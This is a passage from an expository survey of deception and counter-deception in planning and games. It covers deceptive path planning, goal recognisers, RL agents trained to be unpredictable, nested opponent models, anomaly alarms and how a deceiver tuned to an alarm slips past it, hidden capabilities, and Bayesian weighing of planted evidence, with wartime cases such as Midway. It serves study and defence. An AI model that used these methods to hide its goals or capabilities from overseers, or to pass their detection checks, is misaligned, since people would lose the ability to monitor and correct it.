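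(real goal to false goal) + (start to real goal) − (start to false goal)

In the grid, this distance is (6 + 9 − 9)/2, or 3 steps. Walking to B first deceives the observer for longer, but it doesn't bring the walker any closer to A before the deception ends. If there are several false goals, the smallest distance applies.

A defender can use the formula to work out how much warning it will get. If the real goal lies on a shortest route to the false one, the distance is zero, and the defender can identify the real goal only when the agent stops there. If the false goal is directly behind the start, the agent's first step reveals the real goal.

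Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 problems using maps from computer games. They measured what share of routes were still deceptive at different points before the agent came within the critical distance.

| Route | Average length | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortest route** | 216 | 40% | 12% |
| **By way of a false goal** | 375 | 100% | 100% |
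| **By way of the last deceptive point** | 245 | 76% | 74% |
| **The same, avoiding all exposed positions** | 249 | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the goal all the way to the critical distance added 15 percent to the route's length, compared with 74 percent for visiting a false goal. Four in ten of the shortest routes also hid the goal at the halfway point, although the planner that produced them was not designed to hide it. An ambiguous route is therefore weak evidence of deception.

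These calculations assume an observer who never forgets a step or looks away. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) adds limits on attention and memory, and shows that false beliefs can then arise and persist even when nothing is hidden.

### What the recogniser assumes

Cost-based goal recognition usually assumes that the agent behaves as it would if nobody were watching, a setting known as keyhole recognition. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows that the original formula can give strange results when this assumption fails.

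Suppose the walker at (1,6) steps up and then back down. These two steps are equally pointless for both goals, so they should make an observer less sure of what the walker is doing. Instead, the original formula lowers the probability of A from 0.19 to 0.13 and raises that of B. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, an agent keeps circling back to the same square, and the probability of the leading goal rises from 42 percent on the first visit to 48 percent on the tenth. The simpler formula avoids this error, but the circling has no effect on its result.

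One solution is to lower the rate as wasted steps accumulate. This keeps the goals in the same order but moves their probabilities closer together. If confidence falls below a chosen level, the program can also warn that the agent may be deceptive.

Such a warning would produce many false alarms, because people also waste steps when they are lost or avoiding something the observer can't see. Suppose one walker in twenty is a deceiver, every deceiver wastes at least two steps, and one honest walker in ten does the same. Out of 1,000 walkers, the program would flag 50 deceivers and 95 honest walkers, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. It would also miss any deceiver who goes straight up the grid, since that route wastes no steps.

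### Adding deceptive plans to the hypotheses

A more direct repair is to treat "heading for A while pretending to head for B" as a hypothesis of its own. Suppose one walker in five is a deceiver who at first moves exactly like somebody bound for the other goal. When a walker reaches (1,6), the probability of A is then

0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.88

or about 0.27, instead of 0.12. If half of all walkers were deceivers, it would be 0.5, and the step towards B would tell the observer nothing.

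The repaired recogniser still can't pick out the deceivers at this point because they move just like honest walkers. The probability that this walker is a deceiver therefore remains one in five. An observer who assumed a trick and guarded A would be wrong 73 percent of the time. The answer also depends on the one-in-five figure, which a deceiver can change once it knows what the observer expects. Nested models, in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning, deal with that problem.

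Evidence other than an opponent's moves can help reveal its goal. In *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze*, Le et al. (2021) combined players' actions with where they were looking. They report promising results compared with the previous best model in two experiments, with 30 and 40 people. Gaze can give away a goal unintentionally, but an opponent who knows about the eye tracker can look at the wrong place on purpose.

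How much certainty the observer needs depends on what it plans to do. *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Benke, Papasimeon and Miller, 2021) criticises research on deceptive planning for usually measuring success by how much accuracy the observer loses, whereas military deception serves a larger goal.

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, measure the practical effect of deception. In their zero-sum game, a defender sends one unit of reinforcements to one of two goals after each step. The attacker wants as few units as possible at its real goal when it arrives, so a detour helps only if it diverts more units than the extra steps add.

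The equilibrium defender accounts for deception with a simple rule. It tracks one goal, choosing the more likely one if their probabilities differ. Whenever the attacker gets closer to that goal than ever before, the defender reinforces it. Otherwise, it reinforces the other goal. If the tracked goal is the real one, the attacker must eventually cover the whole distance to it, so no detour can reduce the number of units defending it.

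In the grid example, the attacker is heading for A. We can compare the rule with a naive defender who always reinforces the goal the simple formula favours and splits its units evenly when there is a tie. Since A and B seem equally likely to the defender, the equilibrium defender tosses a coin to decide which one to track.

| Attacker's route | Steps | Units at A, naive defender | Units at A, equilibrium defender |
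|---|---|---|---|
| **Left, then up** | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| **Straight up, then left** | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| **One step right, up, then left** | 11 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| **To B, then across to A** | 15 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

A single step to the right at the start makes B look more likely all the way up, and nearly halves the naive defender's total compared with the ambiguous route. Against the equilibrium defender, the same trick leaves the attacker slightly worse off. The drawback of the equilibrium defense, shown in the top row, is that it still sends an average of 1.5 units to B to guard against a trick when the attacker heads openly for A.

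When one goal is more likely than the other, the equilibrium attacker has to randomise. In one of Rostobaya and colleagues' maps, the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent. An attacker heading for the more likely goal turns towards it early one time in three, and otherwise stays longer on the route to the other goal. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so to a defender who sees the attacker pass the first turning, both goals are equally likely.

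On that map, a naive defender placed an average of 11 units at the real goal, compared with 11.4 for the equilibrium defender. On a grid without obstacles, there was no difference. In both comparisons, the attacker played its equilibrium strategy and did not try to exploit a naive defender, so these results don't show that naive recognition is safe. In the grid example, too, the two defenders do equally well against the ambiguous route, and the naive defender falls from 6 units to 3.5 only when the attacker exploits its formula.

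### Observers that learn

An observer who meets the same opponent repeatedly can learn how it deceives instead of assuming a rate of deception such as one in five. Several recent studies train deceivers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The value of these studies as evidence about deception depends largely on whether the observer was also learning.

In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) train agents to be hard to predict. After each episode, a small decision tree learns to predict the agent's moves, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the tree's accuracy. A weight from 0 to 1 sets how much this penalty counts relative to success at the task. In one task, the agent crosses a grid while an opponent puts obstacles in its way. In the other, a minnow has to get past a shark to the far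 side of an arena.

A weight of 0.8 on the grid and 0.5 in the arena best balanced success and unpredictability. Higher weights tended to make the agents erratic and less successful. Adding noise to an ordinary minnow until its moves were equally varied did not make it as hard to predict, so randomness alone does not explain the effect.

Shymanski and colleagues retrained the decision tree after every episode, but the opponents in the games followed fixed rules. The shark always aimed at the minnow's current position. The minnow's destination was not hidden, so the shark had no goal to infer.

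An opponent can also be hard to predict without hiding its goal. In the grid example, a walker bound for A can take its upward and leftward steps in any order, which gives it 84 shortest routes. Its next move may be hard to guess, but its first step to the left already cuts the probability that it is heading for B to 0.12.

*Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings* (Mareddy and Maity, 2025) trains a deceiver and an observer from scratch in the same games. The deceiver is a robber who heads for one of several exits on a seven-by-seven grid. The observer is a police officer who sends one unit of reinforcements per step to whichever exit seems most likely. The table gives the share of units that the trained officer sent to fake exits.

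| Setting | Robber takes the shortest route | Robber trained to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| **Two exits** | 29% | 29% |
| **Two exits, obstacles** | 32% | 29% |
| **Four exits** | 57% | 44% |
| **Four exits, obstacles** | 57% | 78% |
| **Changing exits** | 53% | 40% |
| **Changing exits, obstacles** | 53% | 72% |

Mareddy and Maity conclude that robust deception and counter-deception emerged, but these figures give little support for that. The trained robber misled the officer more than a direct route did in only two of the six settings, and in those two a robber moving at random did about as well, with 75 and 72 percent. The share of units diverted is also a poor measure of the robber's success. A robber who diverts 72 percent of the units over 20 steps finds 5.6 of them at the real exit, more than the 3.8 found by a robber who diverts only 53 percent over 8 steps.

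The measurements also look noisy. An officer who picks between two exits at random should send half the units to the fake one whatever the robber does, but the reported figures for such an officer range from 28 to 64 percent. Smaller differences between robbers could easily be due to chance.

The officer's rewards may explain why it learned little about deception. It earned points mainly for reinforcing the exit the robber had just moved towards, whether or not that was the real one, so training pushed it towards naive goal recognition. In the setting with two exits, an officer using an equilibrium strategy from earlier work wasted fewer units against every type of robber.

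*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of an observer that keeps learning. The observer is a neural network first trained on honest shortest routes. It estimates the probability of each of five goals from the first 40 to 60 percent of each journey, then updates on the full route and the true goal before the next journey. Cao and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times, with 400 journeys per run, on grids of up to 100 by 100 squares.

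A deceiver with a fixed method for keeping its goal ambiguous did well at first, because the observer had seen only honest routes, but got steadily worse as the observer learned its habits. A deceiver that adjusted after every journey also became less effective, because each adjustment responded to an observer that had since changed. Cao and colleagues' method, DeMP, adds a second adjustment every two journeys that accounts for how the observer is changing. DeMP kept the probability that the observer assigned to the true goal lowest throughout, though its routes were slightly longer.

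After each journey, the deceiver learned the exact probability the observer had given each goal, an advantage a real deceiver would rarely have. The observer also made only one small adjustment per journey, so a faster learner might have caught up. It is also unclear how much the observer learned about routes. Cao and colleagues write that the true goal was redrawn for every journey, but also that each run began from one of five fixed pairs of start and goal. If the goal stayed the same within a run, the observer could have learned to name it without looking at the route.

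Cao and colleagues also added pirates who tried to catch the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They tested agents and observers that had already met 50, 200 or 400 times, with 100 trials for each combination. The pirates caught DeMP least often, but they caught every kind of agent more often after more earlier meetings.

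## How to model an opponent that reasons about you

A deceiver has to predict how its target will interpret a false trail, so it needs a model of the target. Wagner and Arkin, in *Acting Deceptively*, gave robots such a model and had them play hide-and-seek. One robot hid in one of three corridors, and another chose a corridor to search. The hider first checked that deception was worthwhile, meaning that its result depended heavily on the seeker's choice and their interests conflicted. It then predicted how each possible false signal would change the seeker's beliefs, and picked the one most likely to send the seeker to a different corridor.

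In simulations, the hider could try to fool the seeker with a heat source, a noise or visible tracks, but each worked only if the seeker had a sensor that could detect it. A hider with no information about the seeker's sensors escaped 78 percent of the time, and one with information about all three escaped 95 percent of the time. A seeker that guessed would have missed the hider 67 percent of the time.

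Wagner and Arkin also tried this with two small wheeled robots. The hider drove towards the wrong corridor, knocking over coloured markers on the way, then turned off to its real hiding place. It escaped in 15 of 20 trials, which is weak evidence because a seeker guessing at random would have missed it in about 13. But it escaped in all 13 trials in which it knocked over the intended markers, which would happen by luck about one time in 200.

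These seekers trusted every signal, so they found the hider less often with sensors than without. A seeker that expected a false trail could rule out the corridor the trail pointed to and find the hider half the time. To expect a false trail, a seeker needs a nested model, which is a model of the hider that includes the hider's model of the seeker.

### One level at a time

A small zero-sum game shows what each extra layer of modelling adds. It is slightly simplified from Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. A coin toss selects Game 1 or Game 2. The first player (he) knows which it is, but the second (she) doesn't. They play the selected game for twelve rounds, seeing each other's moves as they go but the scores only at the end. In each round, he chooses Top or Bottom, she chooses Left, Middle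 or Right, and she pays him the amount shown.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the coin has selected Game 1.

- **Level −1:** He has no model of her and treats her moves as random. Top earns 2 on average and Bottom 2/3, so he plays Top. In Game 2 he would play Bottom.
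- **Level 0:** She assumes he is at level −1. When she sees Top, she infers Game 1 and plays Middle, which costs her nothing.
- **Level 1:** He assumes she is at level 0, so he plays Bottom. She infers Game 2 and plays Left, which would be free in Game 2 but costs her 4 in Game 1.
- **Level 2:** She assumes he is at level 1. When she sees Bottom, she infers Game 1 and plays Right, which earns her 2.

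A level-2 player can also lose by overestimating how far her opponent reasons. If he is at level −1 and honestly plays Top, she infers Game 2, plays Right and loses 2. His earnings per round are as follows:

| | She believes him (level 0) | She assumes the opposite (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **He is honest (level −1)** | 0 | 2 |
| **He lies (level 1)** | 4 | −2 |

At level 3 he would play honestly again, because a level-2 opponent misreads honest play. At level 4 she would go back to believing him. The moves repeat in a cycle, as they do for Crawford's liars and believers, so no level is best against every opponent.

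### What an interactive POMDP keeps track of

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP, the standard way to program this kind of reasoning. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes one agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions for their long-run reward.

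The interactive version adds a model of the opponent to the state. An agent at level *k* assigns a probability to each combination of a state of the world and a model of the opponent at level *k* − 1. That model includes the opponent's aims, possible actions and beliefs, which may include a model of the first agent at level *k* − 2. The chain ends with an agent that does not model any other agent.

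When players can see each other's moves, an update works like this:

1. For each model of the opponent, the agent calculates how likely the opponent's last move was.
2. It uses these likelihoods to update the probability of each model by Bayes' rule.
3. It updates the beliefs inside each model, working out what the opponent would have concluded from the same round.

The third step makes deception possible. A level-1 player in the two-game example can calculate that playing Bottom will convince her it is Game 2, and that she will then play Left. Nobody has to program him to deceive, because he maximises his total reward and the value of a move includes its effect on what she does later.

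The computation this reasoning requires grows quickly with depth. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that if an agent considers M models at each level, solving its problem at level *l* requires solving on the order of M^*l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 1,000 POMDPs at level 3, and even one can be hard to solve. One way to reduce the computation is to sample only some of the possibilities, as in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014).

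*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) instead predicts the opponent with a simpler model, whose computation grows only linearly with the depth of reasoning. This model assumes that the opponent can see the whole state. That is reasonable for an opponent with good sensors, but it leaves little room for deception about the state, such as hiding where tanks are, because the opponent can already see it.

### The opponent missing from the list

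At level 0, her list of hypotheses includes only honest opponents. When a liar plays Bottom in Game 1, she can divide her belief only between "he knows it is Game 1 and is honest" and "he knows it is Game 2 and is honest". With the small amount of randomness that Alon and colleagues give their players, a single play of Bottom favours the second hypothesis by more than 600,000 to 1. Further rounds make her more certain of this wrong conclusion, because Bayes' rule can only move probability between hypotheses already on her list.

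The same limit applies at every level. An agent at level *k* considers opponents at level *k* − 1, while a deceiver at level *k* + 1 has a complete model of the level-*k* agent. To add that deceiver to its list of possible opponents, the agent would need a model containing a full copy of itself, including the list. If the agent instead reasons one level deeper, its new list still omits opponents one level above its new level.

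### Checking whether any known opponent fits

An agent may still notice that something is wrong without knowing what. Alon and colleagues use this idea in ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), which adds an alarm and a fallback policy to an interactive POMDP.

Their main test is a repeated bargaining game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver some share of one unit, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is at level 0 and expects one of three types of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two bargain in their own interest, with different limits on how much they will give away. Refusing a low offer makes sense only against a bargainer, who may then offer more, because a random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the answer.

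A level-1 sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer that neither bargainer would make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts whatever comes next, so the sender cuts its offers sharply. A run of low offers doesn't change the receiver's mind, because a random sender is as likely to produce that sequence as any other. The sender gets 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

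The alarm compares what has happened with what each known type of sender would do:

1. The receiver simulates many games against that type.
2. It compresses each simulated series of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and does the same with the real series. Repetitive offers compress more than random ones, so a real series that compresses unusually well or badly fails the test.
3. It compares its real total reward with the simulated totals. A total too far from the middle of their range also fails.
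4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
5. If no type is left, it abandons its beliefs about the sender and switches to the fallback policy.

In the bargaining game, the receiver's fallback is to refuse every later offer. This hurts the receiver too, but it makes deception less attractive to a sender that can predict the refusal. In a zero-sum game, the fallback is the move whose worst possible outcome is better than that of any other move.

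Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the alarm works. The level-1 sender still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and mix in enough good ones to keep the receiver's total plausible. In their main example, having to do this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent.

By a rough calculation, the sender can still keep slightly more than half of the 12 units in the main example. Random offers average half a unit, so a receiver who accepts all twelve expects 6 units. The reward check accepts totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The lower limit is about 5.4 units, so a sender who gives the receiver just over that keeps about 6.6. If the check accepted totals between the 5th and 95th percentiles, the sender could keep about 7.8, although the compression check might stop it from going that far.

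As defined, the strict setting would reject more than half of genuinely random senders on their final totals alone, while the looser one would reject about one in ten. In simulations by Alon and colleagues, strict settings also triggered the fallback against honest random senders and left the receiver with very little. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings against a deceiver by more than half, and none was best against every sender.

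In the two-game example, the alarm protects a level-1 liar from a level-2 opponent. He expects her to believe him, so when she keeps playing Right, her moves match none of the opponents he considers possible. He falls back on Top in Game 1, which can never lose him points. She adapts by playing Middle, and both then score 0.

The alarm would be much less help to a level-0 player facing a liar. If the liar plays Bottom in every round of Game 1, he behaves exactly like an honest player in Game 2. This loses him nothing, because against Left he gets 4 whether or not he plays Bottom. She would notice if she could see her score, since she expects to lose 0 and is losing 4. But the scores stay hidden until the end, so he passes the test and keeps his whole gain.

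An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. Alon and colleagues note that the receiver may have had a poor model, or the sender may have been more generous than expected.

### Players who see different games

So far, both players have known the rules and the possible payoffs. In a hypergame, each player acts on its own view of the game. In a first-level hypergame, these views differ. In a second-level hypergame, one player also knows the other's view and can plan around it.

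In a hypergame, one player may never have considered the possibility that is true. A Bayesian game, the usual model of hidden information, assumes instead that both players know all the possibilities and are unsure only which one is true.

*Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that hides its aims. The robot must visit regions A and C on a grid and stay out of region B until it has visited C. An observer tries to stop it by moving a trap between four squares. The observer does not know the full task. It assumes the robot is heading for just one of the three regions and infers which one from the robot's latest moves. The robot plans its route partly to control that inference. It finished its task 97 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when the observer knew the task and both sides played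 their equilibrium strategies.

The robot had a perfect model of how the observer made inferences, which a real deceiver would rarely have. Li and colleagues therefore gave the robot its own alarm, which compared the observer's moves with the predicted ones. When the observer switched to random moves after four steps, the alarm went off at the seventh step.

An opponent can also hide its abilities. *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Shi, Han and Fu, 2023) describes a game in which two players contest a ball on a small grid, and one player has a secret move that takes it two squares down. That player starts by playing as though it didn't have the move, then switches once to a strategy that can use it. In one position, the other player believes that stepping left is certain to win, but the secret move gives the first player a 50 percent chance of intercepting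 the ball.

Keeping a move secret raised the deceiver's chance of winning by 0 to about 70 percentage points, depending on the starting position, compared with a game in which the opponent knew about the move. Much of this gain came because the opponent was slow to notice a change in play. Planning around that delay, instead of assuming immediate detection, raised the chance of winning by up to 47 points.

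A hidden capability is usually harder to detect than a hidden aim. A robot that has to reach A and C must eventually move closer to them, so its route is evidence about its task. A player with a secret move can behave exactly like one without it until it starts preparing to use the move, though using it reveals the secret.

### Searching deeper than the opponent

Deception is possible even when both players see everything, as in chess, because a player can look only so far ahead. Hespanha notes in *Application and Value of Deception* that a player who searches deeper can offer the opponent a move that looks good for the next *N* steps but turns out badly later. For example, a program that looks four moves ahead will take a free pawn even if that leads to the loss of its queen on the fifth move.

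If a player can examine only a limited number of positions, the opponent can also create threats on one side of the board to draw the search there while preparing an attack on the other. People often exploited the limits of early chess computers in these ways until faster machines and better evaluation of positions removed the advantage.

Setting a trap is not always deception. A strong player may leave a pawn undefended because the move is best against any opponent. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it is deception only if the player chose the move to make the opponent falsely believe the pawn was safe to take. One test is whether the player would still leave the pawn against an opponent known to search as deeply as the player does.

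If the opponent has a model of who it is playing, it can defend itself without searching further. A strong player seldom gives away a pawn by accident, so an unexplained pawn offer is a reason to spend more time on that line.

### Depth, alarms and equilibrium

Adding levels helps only if the agent picks the right one. In the two-game example, she should assume the opposite of what he says if the chance that he is lying exceeds one in four, and believe him if it is lower. She needs to estimate how often people in his position lie, and assuming a single level doesn't give her that estimate. Alon and colleagues suggest that future versions should consider opponents at every level below the agent's own, which would let the agent weigh honest players and liars together.

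He can avoid the question by playing his equilibrium strategy. Before the first round, he sets his probability of being honest at three quarters and of lying at one quarter, and he keeps those probabilities in every round. He then averages at least 1 per round whatever she does, without needing a model of her. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that a game can have several equilibria, and that an equilibrium doesn't describe what to do when an opponent departs from it. The first objection matters less in two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium strategy gives the same guarantee. The second is more about the extra profit he could miss when she departs from equilibrium than about the safety of his guarantee.

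Hypergames raise a bigger problem for equilibrium play. The opponent in the ball game played an equilibrium strategy for a game without the secret move, so it did not protect her from that move. Equilibrium play is therefore a good default when an agent can list everything the opponent might do and want, as it can in poker. When the list may be incomplete, the agent also needs an alarm, set according to how much harm a false alarm would do.

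An alarm can still come too late. By the time the level-1 liar in the two-game example discovers that his opponent has seen through him, she already knows it is Game 1 and can keep his payoff at 0 from then on. To average 1 per round, he would have had to play the equilibrium strategy from the start, before his moves revealed which game it was.

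## How to weigh evidence that may have been planted

Purple's infrared images became useless as evidence once Green put heaters in every dummy tank. Most opponents fake evidence only some of the time, because faking takes effort and a trick that never varies stops working. Evidence that is only sometimes faked keeps part of its value, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much.

### What planting does to a likelihood ratio

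Suppose an informant reports a certain sign 90 percent of the time when a hypothesis H is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose that an opponent who is not doing H fakes the sign 30 percent of the time, and that the informant reports a faked sign 90 percent of the time. The probability of a report when H is false becomes

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

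so the ratio falls to 0.9/0.34, or about 2.6. Starting from even odds, a report now raises the probability of H to 73 percent instead of 90. Most of the remaining 27 percent is the chance that the opponent planted the sign.

A more accurate informant barely helps, as the table shows.

| How often an opponent not doing H fakes the sign | Ratio with 10% honest false alarms | Ratio with 0.1% honest false alarms |
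|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 9 | 900 |
| **1%** | 8.3 | 90 |
| **10%** | 5 | 9.9 |
| **30%** | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| **Always** | 1 | 1 |

Extra reports add little if the same opponent can fake them all. Two honest, independent reports would have a combined likelihood ratio of 81. If there is a 0.3 chance of a deceiver who always fakes both together, the ratio is 0.81/(0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81), or 3.2. Further reports that the deceiver can also fake cannot raise it above 1/0.3, or 3.3. An analyst who allowed for planting in each report separately and multiplied the two ratios would get 7, more than twice the correct value.

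The faking rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation, so an analyst can try several values and see whether the decision changes. Here, rates of 10 and 50 percent give ratios of 5 and 1.8. If both ratios lead to the same decision, the analyst doesn't need a more precise rate.

An opponent can also make a genuine warning less convincing by sending false ones first. *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, from a US Army field manual on battlefield deception, describes how three German warships escaped from Brest in February 1942. The Germans had jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the atmosphere. The operators ignored the jamming on the day of the escape because, in their experience, it was just as likely on any other day.

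### Competing hypotheses

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, observed that analysts tend to judge evidence by whether it supports the one hypothesis they already believe, and overlook that it may fit others equally well. Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed a procedure called the analysis of competing hypotheses to correct this. Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, summarise it in five steps:

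1. Draw up a matrix of all the possible hypotheses and the significant evidence and assumptions for and against each.
2. Draw tentative conclusions about how likely each hypothesis is, given the evidence.
3. Check how much the conclusions depend on a few critical items.
4. Report the conclusions.
5. Identify future observations that would show events taking a different course.

Stech and Elsässer argue that step 2 can make analysts easier to deceive. In this step, analysts judge how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and people tend to do this by asking whether the evidence is typical of the hypothesis. They don't ask how likely the same evidence would be if the hypothesis were false, which is the probability a deceiver raises.

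Their example is the detection of krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. An analyst reasons that uranium enrichment releases krypton, so the country is probably enriching uranium and probably has a nuclear weapons programme. (The krypton that indicates a weapons programme actually comes from reprocessing spent reactor fuel, but this doesn't affect the logic.) But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so a country with many pipelines may have krypton for that reason. The country might also release the gas on purpose, as an inexpensive way to deter its neighbours.

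Suppose one such country in ten has a programme, and analysts detect krypton in 80 percent of countries with one and 40 percent of those without. The ratio is 2, so a detection raises the probability of a programme from 10 percent to only 18 percent. If a fifth of the countries without a programme release krypton to simulate one, and analysts detect it in 80 percent of those countries, a detection raises the probability to only 16 percent.

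Stech and Elsässer's revision changes the procedure in four ways:

- The analyst estimates the probability of each item of evidence twice, once supposing the hypothesis is true and once supposing it is false.
- The list of hypotheses includes plans in which the opponent hides or fakes things, as well as a catch-all "Other".
- A program ranks possible observations by the ratio of the two probabilities.
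- The analyst counts evidence that should have appeared and didn't.

The ranking separates the signs an opponent has to hide from those it might fake and those that aren't evidence either way, so analysts know where to look. A deception planner can use the same ranking. The ranking leaves out prior probabilities, which Stech and Elsässer think are likely to be biased, but an analyst has to add them back to reach a conclusion.

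Missing evidence is easy to overlook. Heuer describes an experiment in which experts saw a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, and those given an incomplete version failed to notice what was missing. To use an absence as evidence, the analyst has to ask how likely it would be under each hypothesis. If a sign appears 90 percent of the time when H is true and 10 percent of the time when H is false, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which is strong evidence against H. If H is true and an opponent manages to hide the sign completely half the time, the ratio rises to 0.61, and the absence is much weaker evidence.

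In 1944 the Allies tried to convince the Germans that an attack on Norway was coming. Decoded German messages showed no large movement of troops out of Norway, and the Allies took this as proof that the deception was working. But according to the US Army's manual, Hitler kept the troops there because he regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny", and would have done so without the deception.

Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006), in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, object to another piece of Heuer's advice, to discard evidence that barely distinguishes between the hypotheses. A deceiver concentrates on the strong signs, so the weak ones may be the only genuine evidence left. Suppose one strong, planted sign favours H with a likelihood ratio of 6, and four independent weak signs each have a ratio of 0.6. All five together give 6 × 0.6⁴, or about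 0.78, which is slightly against H, whereas an analyst who discarded the weak signs would be left with a ratio of 6 in favour of H.

### A faulty source or a coordinated deception

Stech and Elsässer use the term "local deception" for faults in a single source, such as a broken sensor, and "global deception" for an enemy plan that hides and fakes many things at once. A photograph may show nothing because of fog or because of a smokescreen, and an informant may invent a story to earn more money or because he works for the enemy. One report may look the same in either case. Over many reports, local faults should follow no consistent pattern, while a plan should produce false reports that agree with each other.

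Suppose that H in the first example turns out to be false. If one source reported the sign, the odds are about 4 to 1 that the opponent planted it. If two sources reported it, the odds rise to about 35 to 1, because independent errors rarely coincide. The calculation fails if the sources can be wrong for the same reason, as when the same fog covers two cameras or two informants repeat the same rumour.

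R. V. Jones, a physicist in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, proposed ways to expose a coordinated deception. One was to examine anything odd through several channels, such as intercepted radio, photographs and public sources, and at finer and coarser resolution. A deceiver rarely controls every channel. If two sources report the sign but a third that the opponent cannot fake does not, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.36, so the three observations together count against H. If the third also reports it, the ratio rises to 29.

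Both agreement and disagreement between items of evidence can look suspicious. Pope and colleagues treat strong inconsistency as a possible sign of deception, whereas Stech and Elsässer look for too much consistency. The strongest sign is when the channels an opponent can fake agree with each other but the ones it can't fake disagree with them. An analyst should decide which channels the opponent can fake before reading the reports, because otherwise almost any pattern could count as evidence of a trick.

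Jones also advised comparing more than averages. Fake radio traffic may contain the right average number of messages per day but vary too little from day to day. This test requires good records of genuine traffic.

His other suggestion was to stage an operation that forces the enemy to reveal more. American codebreakers did something similar in 1942, when they suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. They had the base announce that it was short of fresh water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Such a message would have been very unlikely if AF had been anywhere else.

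### The Midway reconstruction

In June 1942 the Japanese navy set out to invade Midway and destroy the rest of the US Pacific Fleet. The Americans had worked out more than 90 percent of the plan, and used false radio traffic to suggest that their aircraft carriers were still in the south-west Pacific. The carriers were waiting near Midway, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

Stech and Elsässer reconstructed what the Japanese could have concluded from their own intelligence. Japanese planners had raised three possibilities in their exercises, including an ambush, but never compared all three against all the evidence. Stech and Elsässer added a fourth, "Other", and connected the hypotheses to the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that a program updates as each piece of evidence comes in.

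| What the American fleet will do | Starting probability | By April | By May | By 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Be surprised, then come to retake Midway** | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| **Be surprised and not respond** | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| **Wait near Midway in ambush** | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| **Something else** | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Some of the most important clues were things that were missing. Radio traffic placed the carriers in the South Pacific, but they had no obvious objective there, and the Japanese had not seen them in the area since 17 May. Patrols from Midway had also extended their range from 500 to 700 miles.

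Raising a probability from 9 to 98 percent takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 500. Stech and Elsässer chose the evidence and estimated its probabilities 62 years after the battle, when they knew that the Americans had set an ambush. An analyst in May 1942 might have thought that longer patrols were a normal precaution five months after Pearl Harbor. If, for example, hindsight squared every ratio, so that 2 became 4 and 3 became 9, correcting for it would lower the probability of an ambush to roughly 69 percent. The missing carriers also account for several of the clues, so the combined ratio would be too high if the network treated those clues as independent.

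A simple count of the evidence gives a much less dramatic result. By the revised method, nine items favoured an ambush and seven opposed it, while eight favoured the response the Japanese expected and nine opposed it. This is enough to show that the Japanese plan assumed a response no better supported than an ambush, but not that a Japanese analyst would have been nearly certain of an ambush.

Stech and Elsässer suggest that a Japanese feint towards New Guinea or Australia in late May might have revealed that the carriers had left. This suggestion depends less on hindsight than the 98 percent figure does, because a planner could have seen the value of a feint without knowing where the carriers were.

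To test the method more fairly, researchers could give analysts disguised evidence from many episodes, including some with no deception, and have them set the probabilities before learning what happened.

### What controlled trials found

Several controlled trials have tested the standard method, though not Stech and Elsässer's revision. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just trained in the method with untrained colleagues on the same probability problem. The trained group's probabilities were less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more, and marginally less accurate.

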